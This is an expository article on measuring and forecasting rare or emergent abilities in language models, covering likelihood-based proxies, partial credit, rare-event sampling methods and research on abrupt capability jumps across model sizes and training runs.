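The log-likelihood of one reference answer covers only a single token sequence, but most graders accept more than one. A model can write 1024 as one token, as "10" followed by "24", or as four separate digits, and the text looks the same each time. It can also write "1,024" or "The answer is 1024". If it works through a problem in writing first, every line of reasoning that ends in the right answer adds to the success rate.

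In programming exercises, the probability of the reference answer can be far lower than the model's success rate. Suppose the reference program has 100 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 80%. The probability of the whole program is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 billion. The same model might solve the exercise in 20% of attempts by writing other programs that work. The reference answer would then account for about a billionth of its successes.

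The probability of the reference answer is still a lower bound on the success rate, as long as the grader would accept that answer. If the model in this example had failed 3,000 times in a row, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000, but the lower bound is 1 in 5 billion, so the range is too wide to be of much use. Researchers therefore mostly use likelihood to compare models, and test whether small models with higher likelihoods also score higher when scaled up.

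### Choosing training data with models that score near zero

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this on the practical problem of choosing the better of two text collections for training a language model. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they checked whether the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better model with 1 billion parameters. They call the share of correct predictions the decision accuracy, which would be 50% for random guessing.

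On the average of ten multiple-choice tests, the ordinary scores of models with 150 million parameters picked the right collection about 80% of the time. On the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, small models almost never write a working program, and their ordinary scores predicted almost nothing. When the researchers instead ranked the small models by the probability they gave the reference answers, adjusted for length, decision accuracy rose to about 80%, even though the target was still the share of working programs from the largest models. Small models with about 0.01% of the largest models' training computation were enough for these tests. This is good evidence that there can be real differences between models that all score near zero.

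The same change did not help on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. Decision accuracy stayed close to chance until the researchers also ranked the largest models by likelihood, which raised it above 80%. One possible reason is that the largest models' ordinary scores were too low to rank them reliably. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, a score of 2% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If most models score within a point of each other, many of the 300 comparisons are decided mostly by chance, so no method can predict them reliably.

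Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the same models to study why some tests give better predictions than others. They defined a test's signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the average score, and its noise as the fluctuation in one model's score over the last part of training, also relative to the average. Neither quantity alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

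They then replaced each test's ordinary score with bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the reference answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table shows the effect on four tests that are hard for small models. The decision accuracies measure how well results from models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking of models with 1 billion.

| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio, ordinary score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, ordinary score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
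|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |

These gains are probably less useful than they look, because the paper's formula for decision accuracy applies the same score to small and large models. The 90% for MATH therefore seems to mean that small models' likelihoods predict large models' likelihoods, not which large models solve more problems. The DataDecide results on mathematics are consistent with this, since likelihood helped there only when it was also the target.

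Bits per byte also made some predictions worse. Heineman and colleagues used models with up to about 1 billion parameters to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion. Using bits per byte reduced the prediction error on 73% of the 30 tests, including a drop from 38.6% to 5.9% on GSM8K. But the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on a test of Jeopardy questions.

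### Why wrong options matter

In multiple-choice grading, a model is correct only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.1% and the most probable wrong option 0.2%, while a larger model gives them 1% and 2%. The probability of the right option has risen tenfold, but the larger model is still wrong. If the wrong option had risen only to 0.9%, the larger model would have been right. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

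Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues made this argument in a 2024 paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that each step in converting the right answer's likelihood into a multiple-choice score weakened its relationship with model size. The probabilities of particular wrong options fluctuate as models grow, so a smooth trend in the right option's probability isn't enough to predict which option will be most probable.

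Magnusson and colleagues tried two scores that subtract the probability of the wrong options, and both lost the advantage that likelihood has in small models. They behaved much like ordinary accuracy, which did better than likelihood only when the small models had at least about a tenth of the largest models' training computation.

The total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted the larger models' accuracy about as well as the probability of the right option alone. The researchers suggest that this total may reflect how much text on the subject a model was trained on. A model trained on a lot of biology will give any biological answer, even a false one, a higher probability. Likelihood can therefore rise steadily in small models before they can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is a useful predictor for some tests, but a rising likelihood doesn't show that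 small models already have a weak version of the ability.

### Credit for part of a task

Partial credit measures how far the model gets on the actual task. Edit distance measured this for the digits of an arithmetic answer. In a task with many steps, a tester can count the steps the model completes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had completed an average of 16 steps. Under pass-or-fail scoring, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that could not complete the first step.

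Counting only full completions gives weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. Suppose Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its own. If the two models were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 attempts, the chance that all three would belong to Mythos Preview is (10 × 9 × 8)/(20 × 19 × 18), or 10.5%. Including the equally likely case where all three belong to Opus 4.6 doubles this to a *p*-value of 0.21. If Mythos Preview's result stayed the same, Opus 4.6 would have to fail at least 16 attempts without a success for the *p*-value to fall below 0.05.

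Comparing the average number of steps completed can distinguish two models with far fewer attempts than comparing success rates. If each model's step count has a standard deviation of about five, the difference between two averages of ten attempts has a standard error of 2.2 steps. A gap of six steps would then be statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.015), even if neither model ever finished the task.

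Models that average 16 steps per attempt can have very different success rates. The rate is zero if every attempt stops after step 16, but 50% if half the attempts finish and the other half fail at the first step. If each attempt stops at its first failure and every step has the same chance of success, an average of 16 implies a 95.3% chance per step and a 22% chance of finishing. At that rate, a model would still fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time.

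One very hard step near the end could therefore keep the success rate at zero while the average number of steps completed rises steadily with model size. The average also depends on how the designers divided the task. If they split an easy early stage into ten steps instead of two, every model that passes that stage gains eight steps.

Recording where each attempt stopped is more informative than recording only whether it succeeded. The success rate is the chance of passing the first stage, multiplied by the chance of passing the second for attempts that reach it, and so on. But few attempts reach the later stages. If a task has five stages and each has a 10% pass rate, 1,000 attempts leave about 100 after the first stage, ten after the second and one after the third, so the pass rates of the last two stages remain almost unmeasured.

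### Splitting a rare success into common stages

Splitting solves this problem by copying the attempts that pass. In the five-stage example, the success rate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The software runs 1,000 attempts through the first stage, and about 100 pass. It makes ten copies of each and continues all 1,000 copies with fresh random choices, and about 100 of those pass the second stage. It repeats this through the fifth stage, then multiplies the five observed pass rates to estimate the overall success rate.

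If the stages are equally long, the work equals about 1,000 complete attempts. Plain sampling with 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing no successes. Splitting would measure each stage's pass rate with a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product of all five with an error of about 21%. Plain sampling needs about 22 successes to match that precision, which takes about 2.2 million attempts, more than 2,000 times as much work as splitting.

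This calculation assumes that all attempts that pass a stage are equally likely to succeed. In practice, some will have passed in a way that cannot lead to full success. If only two of the 100 survivors can go further, the rest of the run consists of variations on those two, and the estimate depends heavily on how many viable attempts happened to survive.

Splitting also requires a way to measure progress in unfinished text. For a single known answer, each token can be a stage, but the log-likelihood already gives the answer's probability without sampling. When many answers are acceptable, splitting needs a score for how likely unfinished text is to lead to one of them, which a grader that scores only final answers doesn't provide.

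### Measurements on very small models

Wu and Hilton began the study of this problem in language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. The model always picks its top token, so only the input is random, unlike in repeated attempts at one question. The difficulty is the same, though, because some tokens come out on top only once in a billion inputs.

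Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied a version of splitting to the same problem. They used three tiny models with one, two and four layers, eight types of input, and target tokens with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They calculated the reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. At a rate of one in a billion, that many inputs produce only about four hits, so the rarest reference values have a relative error of about 48%.

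The method measures progress by how far the target token's score trails that of its best rival. The software sets each stage's threshold as it runs, so that about 40% of the samples pass. At that rate, reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages. Text cannot change by tiny amounts, so the software works on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes just before it scores the next token. The software copies the samples that pass, then changes each copy's activations in many small random steps, following a formula for how activations are typically distributed.

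The errors varied greatly from token to token. Their typical size ranged from a factor of about five to more than 1,000, depending on the model and type of input. Repeated runs for the same token usually agreed to within about 25%, so a tester who ran the method several times might trust the answer even if it was hundreds of times too low.

Most of the severe errors seem to come from the formula for the activations. An unbiased sampling method can't correct for a wrong formula, because it samples from the distribution the formula describes. Parulekar and Liu checked the formula's effect on 12 tokens with the hardest type of input. With a bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With their usual formula, which allows more extreme values, 8% were.

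Wu and Hilton's search methods often found no suitable inputs and returned an estimate of zero. Another of their methods, which recombines parts of observed activations as if the parts were independent, tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. This method took 1.3 seconds per token on the two-layer model, while splitting took almost seven minutes. Plain sampling is also slow, but one large run gives estimates for every token in the vocabulary, so splitting is most attractive when only a few tokens matter.

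### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a related method from molecular physics to ordinary text generation. The method generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to shift computation towards the promising ones. Each unfinished answer has a weight, which keeps the final estimate correct.

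Suppose the software has begun 100 stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look promising. It can make 50 copies of those two and keep 50 of the others. The promising copies have a total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and the others have a total weight of 0.98. If five promising copies and none of the others end as successes, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Over many runs, the estimates average to the true success rate even if the software misidentifies which stories are promising, although such mistakes make individual runs less precise.

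The experiments measured harmful outputs instead of correct answers, but the arithmetic is the same. One test estimated how often a given opening led to a toxic story in TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Based on about a million plain samples, the rate was 0.00124%. Each run of the new method used 14,336 samples. The table compares three ways to group unfinished stories. A saving below one means the method did worse than plain sampling.

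| Grouping of unfinished stories | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0021% | 0.0070% | 0.18 times |
| By toxicity so far | 0.0019% | 0.0048% | 0.38 times |
| By the model's activations at first, then by toxicity (best version) | 0.0013% | 0.0020% | 2.2 times |

The toxicity score was a poor guide by itself, because the first words of a story seldom show how it will end. The model's activations contained more information about the ending, but the best version still only halved the number of samples needed, a much smaller reduction than the ideal one in the five-stage example. The spread of its estimates was still about 1.6 times their average, so a single run could not distinguish a rate of 0.001% from one of 0.003%. The reference value is also imprecise, because it is based on about 13 toxic stories.

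Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on requests for harmful content, with 1,024 samples per run. For disinformation, where the rate was 2.6%, the estimates from five runs had a spread of 0.52 percentage points, while plain sampling would have had a spread of about 0.50. For illegal goods, where the rate was 0.25%, the spread was 0.07 points, compared with about 0.16 for plain sampling. Five runs are too few for a firm comparison, but it makes sense that the method helps little when plain sampling already finds many cases.

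Using this method on a test of skill would require a way to tell from a half-written answer whether it is likely to succeed. An exact-match grader can't score unfinished reasoning the way the toxicity classifier can score an unfinished story. Activations might provide that signal, though these experiments don't show whether they predict correct answers as well as they predict toxic ones.

### Importance weights

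Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that succeeds more often, then scales each success down. If the original model gives an answer a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the altered model gives it 1 in 10, each success counts as 1/1,000, a ratio called the importance weight. In 1,000 attempts, the altered model succeeds about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × (1/1,000)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's success rate.

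The method goes wrong when the altered model rarely produces some kinds of success. Suppose a question has two right answers, and the original model gives each a probability of 1 in 20,000. The altered model raises the first to 1 in 10 but lowers the second to 1 in 10 million. Almost every run of 1,000 attempts will miss the second answer, so the estimate will be about half the true success rate. About one run in 10,000 will include the second answer, with a weight of 500, which pushes the estimate to about 50%. The estimate is correct on average over all possible runs, even though no single run comes close to the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

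Long answers make this worse, because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the original model gives each token a probability 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight of a 100-token answer is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) created the altered model by training a copy of the original to produce the rare event more often. The training penalises the copy for moving too far from the original, and the penalty grows when the weights become unstable. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma 2 model (about 2.6 billion). The tests covered more than 300 rare events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

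The method reduced computation most for events that depend on whether particular tokens appear in the output. For probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of plain sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. Once trained, a copy of GPT-2 needed only 128 samples per estimate. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, on average 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to show that one model succeeds twice as often as another.

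Savings are smaller for less rare events, which plain sampling can find with fewer samples. Yang and colleagues cite a method by Angell and colleagues that shifts a model's activations instead of retraining it, and that reduced the number of samples 10- to 20-fold at probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. This method needs some examples of the event to start from, which are hard to get if the event almost never happens. Training a copy of the model avoids this but requires a score that changes smoothly and guides training towards the event, such as a token's probability, so a program's success on its test cases would not work.

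Importance sampling also ties the samples to one definition of success. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of changing the definition afterwards by lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the event's probability from 0.004% to 0.029%. Two methods that steer the model towards the event gave estimates about 60% too low when applied to their old samples. The weighted ensemble's error was smaller, between 1% and 14% depending on the grouping, because its samples all come from the original model. A tester would face the same problem after correcting a grader that had rejected some right answers.

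### Moving the threshold with extra training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A copy fine-tuned on solved examples could serve as the altered model for a test of skill. Snell and colleagues instead used such copies to forecast the point at which larger models would start to score above chance without fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning makes the visible rise in scores start at weaker models, and that more examples make it start at even weaker ones.

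They measured a model's general strength by its loss on ordinary text, where a lower loss means a stronger model. They described the score as flat down to some loss *E* and rising in a straight line below it:

score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*.

Here *B* is the score from guessing and *A* is the steepness of the rise. A higher *E* means that weaker models already score above chance. The researchers fine-tuned many saved versions of a small model on different numbers of examples, *D*, and fitted the formula

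*E*(*D*) = *k*(ln *D*)ᵃ + *C*,

where *k*, *a* and *C* are constants. They then set *D* to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains, to predict where scores would rise without fine-tuning.

Suppose the rise starts at a loss of 2.10 with 6,400 examples, 2.03 with 1,600 and 1.96 with 400. Each fourfold cut lowers the starting point by 0.07. If this continues down to five examples, the rise should start at about 1.74 in models without fine-tuning. The forecast extends the trend by 0.22, which is more than the 0.14 covered by the measurements, so the smallest sets of examples, often a few hundred, matter most to the result.

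The main experiment used OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the formula only to versions of the smallest model, then used the larger models to find the loss at which scores actually began to rise. They did this for four benchmarks: GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). All four predictions were within 0.1 of the actual loss.

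An error of 0.1 in the loss can mean a large error in model size. In a separate forecast for LLaMA 2 models on APPS, the difficult programming test, Snell and colleagues predicted that the rise would start at a loss about 0.15 below that of the model with 70 billion parameters. They estimated that this loss corresponds to a model with about 325 billion parameters, nearly five times as many. At that rate, if the predicted loss were off by 0.1, the predicted model size could be off by a factor of two or three. The forecast range was 250 to 500 billion parameters, and nobody has trained the larger LLaMA 2 models needed to test it.

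The successful forecasts also covered only a short range. The researchers removed the strongest versions of the small model one by one to find when the method would fail. It could predict the start of the rise from models with 4.3 times less training computation on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. If training data grow in proportion to model size, even the 4.3-fold gap is only about a twofold difference in size. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded, which the researchers attributed to noise.

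OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extended much further ahead, but it relied on problems that small models already solved occasionally. Snell and colleagues had a much harder task because they started from models whose scores looked like guessing. Their method is also useful for short-range forecasts. It correctly predicted that a second series of OpenLLaMA models, trained on different text, would start to improve on MMLU earlier than the first.

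The fine-tuning method needs solved examples of the task, preferably ones that teach the whole skill. Snell and colleagues expect it to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as an AI agent's multi-step tasks. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the starting point. It may speed up a change that larger models go through by themselves, or it may bring out an ability that the small model already had.

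The method does not estimate the success rate of the original small model. Its formula treats every score before the bend as guessing, so it cannot distinguish a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts from one that never succeeds. The method can therefore predict where a rise will become visible on a chart, but not whether the rise begins there.

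## Jumps that remain under finer measurement

Some flat stretches on a chart remain even when researchers measure the probability of the right answer instead of counting successes, so too few attempts can't explain them all. On certain tests, models stay at the level of guessing by this measure until their general training reaches a certain point. Other abilities appear within a short stretch of training, or appear in one training run but not in another that differs only in its random starting values.

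### A threshold in the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, the average loss on the general text they learn from. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a saved version about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of size.

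On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese exam called C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three large models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores rose gradually. (At that loss, the right next token typically has a probability of about 11%.) Because these are two kinds of test, each in two languages, the shared threshold is less of a coincidence than it would be for four unrelated tests.

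The table shows what one saved model would need to be distinguished from guessing with 80% power. For GSM8K, the guessing score is 2.6%, the score from always giving the most common answer.

| Test | Questions | Guessing score | Smallest detectable gain | Share of answers the model must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25% | 1.0 point | 1.4% |
| C-Eval | 1,346 | 25% | 3.3 points | 4.4% |
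| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.6% | 1.2 points | 1.3% |
| GSM8K in Chinese | 1,212 | 2.6% | 1.3 points | 1.3% |

A real success rate that rose from 0.001% to 0.1% would look flat on all four, so the ordinary scores can't show that models above the threshold lack the ability.

Du and colleagues' better evidence comes from MMLU and C-Eval, where they also computed the probability each model gave the correct option. This probability, which requires no sampling of answers, also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. They also used a Brier score that adds up the squared errors on all four options. It fell before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving every option 25%. They point out that a model that always chooses option A with certainty scores 1.5, so a model can halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers.

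Du and colleagues use the same argument against Schaeffer and colleagues, who had found that the Brier score smoothed out jumps in the LaMDA family. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on those tasks, but this depends on their guess about how the earlier paper scaled its scores.

Even so, steady growth in what models know could produce a bend at 2.2. Suppose the share of MMLU answers that models know quadruples each time the loss falls by 0.2, from 0.1% at a loss of 2.6 to 25.6% at 1.8. If they guess on the rest, their expected scores are 25.1%, 25.3%, 26.2%, 29.8% and 44.2%. On a chart, these scores would appear to rise above chance at about 2.2. The average probability of the right option could bend in the same way, but it would be less noisy, so a statistical test on the flat part might reveal a slope too slight to see.

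Du and colleagues used only exact match for GSM8K, and there is some evidence that finer measurement would give a different result. They note that even the largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on this test. But when Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues sampled the Pythia models repeatedly, their success rates on GSM8K followed a fairly regular trend. Lucky answers may account for some of those successes, but the flat stretch on GSM8K probably appears at least partly because the measurement was too coarse to detect low success rates.

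### Abilities that appear at random times

A training run starts from random weights, which are generated from a number called the seed, so runs with different seeds can produce different models even if everything else is the same. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Each run has 154 saved versions, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

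The researchers gave the models short prompts with only one correct next token. In a copying task, for example, the prompt contains a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and the model has to supply that number. They counted the ability as present once the correct token became the most likely one.

The models acquired the copying ability at very different points in training. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Some runs of smaller models never acquired it. The probability of the right token stayed very small for most of training and then rose sharply between two saved versions. Since the researchers computed this probability directly, a shortage of attempts can't explain the jump.

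To find the cause, they looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws information from. For copying, one useful head looks at the previous token and another finds the matching place in the earlier string. The causal test had three steps:

1. Take the last saved version without the ability and the first one with it.
2. Run the older version on the prompt, but replace one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the newer version, and record how much the probability of the right token changes.
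3. Replace the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together.

Changing only these attention patterns let the older version recover most of the newer one's advantage. This is good evidence that the older version already had much of what the task required and mainly lacked the right patterns. But the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the size of the recovery is somewhat inflated.

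Experiments on artificial tasks, where the researchers knew the correct attention pattern, suggest the same conclusion. On one task with long inputs, models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned almost immediately when the researchers biased attention towards the correct pattern.

These results are limited evidence of a sudden change. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, so 1,000 steps cover about 2 billion tokens, and a rise that takes 500 steps would look instantaneous. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% would be visible only on a logarithmic chart. The tasks are simple, and each result concerns a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so the average score over hundreds of prompts would rise more gradually than the score on any one prompt.

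### Runs that split into two groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used much smaller models and far more training runs. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two groups, one high and one low, with few in between.

As models got larger, the average score rose fairly smoothly, but the most common score jumped from low to high. The share of runs that scored above 20% also grew gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen the jump and concluded that models must reach a certain size to learn the ability, although some smaller models had learned it.

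The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found one abrupt change across the whole set of runs. Highly successful models appeared at three layers but not at two, well before most runs succeeded. They interpret this change as marking the minimum capacity for the task. The estimate of that minimum depends on the number of runs, because a model size with no observed successes may still have a small chance of success. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the rule of three puts the upper limit on that chance at 1.5% per run.

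To study real language models with less compute, they took two Qwen2.5 models, randomised the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained 80 copies further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. The copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around or above 25%. The split was statistically significant and also appeared in the loss.

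However, this experiment provides little evidence about knowledge, because the models near 0% failed to answer in the multiple-choice format and guessing would score 25%. It shows that learning a format can be all or nothing, but full training runs of large models might not split in the same way, since these copies shared most of their original training.

### A million attempts on one model

Training runs are a sample too, and the formula for dividing attempts among questions also applies to them. Suppose a researcher trains *R* models of one size and makes *n* attempts with each. If *pⱼ* is the success rate of run *j*, the variance of the overall average is

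Var(*pⱼ*)/*R* + E[*pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*)]/(*Rn*).

Only more training runs reduce the error that comes from differences between runs. Suppose 30% of runs learn a task and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest practically never succeed. The average success rate for models of this size is then 27%. A million attempts on one model would measure that model's rate to within about 0.03 percentage points, but the result would be either about 90% or about zero, and the standard deviation between models is 41 points. Ten models with 100 attempts each would estimate the average with a standard error of 13 points, using only 1,000 attempts in total.

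One failed run gives almost no information about how often models of that size succeed. By the calculation behind the rule of three, their success rate could still be as high as 95%. Ten failures in a row lower that limit to 26%, and about 60 lower it to 5%. Likewise, the ten successes out of ten in Baherwani and colleagues' larger models are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

If a run scores 90% when it learns a skill and 0% when it doesn't, scores from one run per model size can easily appear to jump, even though the chance of learning the skill changes gradually with size.

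| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that learn the skill | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 9% | 27% | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| One possible result with a single run each | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises in a straight line, but with a single run per size, there is a 57% chance of a clean jump from 0% to 90%, which could come at any of four places. There is also a 41% chance that some larger model fails even though a smaller one succeeded.

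Averaging over runs would give a smooth curve, even though no individual model in this example is ever partly able to do the task. Averaging also smooths out jumps during training. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100%, with one run jumping every 10,000 steps, their average rises ten points at a time.

Researchers can rarely afford to repeat large training runs. Training Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model took 20 days on 2,048 processors. But their three large models followed nearly the same curve of score against loss, which suggests that luck in training matters less on broad tests such as MMLU than on a single narrow skill. A broad test draws on many skills, so a run that is late to learn one may be early to learn another.

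### Many small jumps in a smooth average

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a theory of why the average loss falls smoothly. It proposes that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

The theory assumes that the *k*th most useful skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1). If each missing skill adds the same amount of loss to every token that needs it, then after a model has learned the first *n* skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the sum of the remaining skills' shares, which is roughly proportional to *n*^−*α*. If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size, so this loss falls as a power of size.

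Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in Pythia models. At that value, learning one more skill reduces the remaining loss of a model with 1,000 skills by only about 0.008%, so a complete jump on one skill would be invisible in the average loss. The theory also implies that a skill needed half as often should appear in a model about 1.9 times as large, so a skill's frequency in the training text could in principle help forecast when it will appear.

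"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes an artificial test with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly.

Results were less clear-cut on real text, where Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but for most it improved at several. The theory can explain this gradual improvement if most tokens depend on many skills, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also note that the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run per size.

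Later work has found more steps that smooth averages hide. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose losses changed together during training and found breakthroughs that the overall loss had hidden, both in arithmetic and in English text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) released loss records for a million tokens. It displays examples in which the loss drops within a short part of training, at widely different times. These examples were selected for their clear signals, so they don't show how common such drops are. Baherwani and colleagues' results also fit the theory, and one of the skills they saw appear abruptly, continuing a numbered list, is one that Michaud and colleagues had already identified.

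Other work challenges parts of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for treating skills as independent, when some may build on others. Such dependence would also undermine forecasts based on frequency alone, since a model might have to learn a rarer skill before a common one. In the theoretical model of *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel instead of one after another.

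The odd-or-even task is an imperfect example of all-or-nothing learning. Windows on Theory describes an experiment on the same kind of task in which the network's weights on the relevant bits had been growing gradually before error and loss dropped abruptly. So the output can jump, even under a continuous measure, after steady progress inside the network.

### Whether a rare success counts as ability

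Suppose repeated sampling shows that a small model succeeds on 0.001% of attempts and a larger one on 0.1%. One view is that this is real progress, because the larger model needs a hundredth as many attempts to produce a right answer. In a thousand attempts, the larger model has a 63% chance of at least one success, and the smaller one about 1%. This difference is useful in practice wherever a computer can check answers reliably, as with formal proofs. Researchers may also be able to use the trend to predict that a still larger model will succeed often.

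On the other view, neither model can do the task. In his 2023 reply to the critics of emergence, Wei argued that people who ask for 15 + 23 want 38, and that partial credit for 37 is arbitrary and of little use. This is a fair objection to edit distance, but it doesn't apply to rare successes, because a model that answers 38 once in a thousand attempts needs no partial credit for that answer. The better objection is that the user sees 999 wrong answers for every right one, so a success rate of 0.1% is useless to them unless they can recognise the right answer.

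Both sides can agree on the success rates and still disagree about whether to call them an ability, but their disagreement about prediction is more substantial. Wei wrote that smooth measures would be very significant if they let researchers predict exact-match scores, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that they do. Finding a smooth curve after the larger models exist is much easier than forecasting their scores beforehand. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, similarly said that Schaeffer and colleagues' paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will show abrupt improvement, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

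Newer evidence doesn't resolve Wei's objection for the flat part of a curve. Krajewski and colleagues made accurate forecasts using models that already scored clearly above chance. Hu and colleagues made forecasts at very low success rates, but only over a small increase in model size, and some of their tasks improved faster than the formula allows.

Wei also gave examples of jumps that seem to remain under smooth measures. When models transliterate text into phonetic symbols, the loss itself has a large kink. On some other tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply, so extending the early trend would predict the wrong direction. More attempts per model would not change either pattern, though more training runs might. In one of Zhao and colleagues' artificial tasks, the average score fell over a range of model sizes only because fewer runs succeeded, while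 the successful runs kept improving.

### Telling a steep curve from a break

Each training step changes a model's weights only slightly, so a break within a run is in practice a rise that is extremely fast compared with what came before. Models of different sizes come from separate runs, so their success rates need not lie on a smooth curve. The table lists observations that would help distinguish the two cases.

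| Observation | Steep smooth curve | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Models between two existing sizes | Success rates fill the gap | The gap remains, however close the sizes |
| Many runs at each size | One group of scores that moves up | Two groups with few runs between them |
| Logarithm of the right answer's probability during training | Rises long before the answer becomes the most likely one | Stays flat, then rises within a few steps |
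| Small models compared with a guessing control | Rates above the control and rising | Rates no higher than the control, with a low upper limit |
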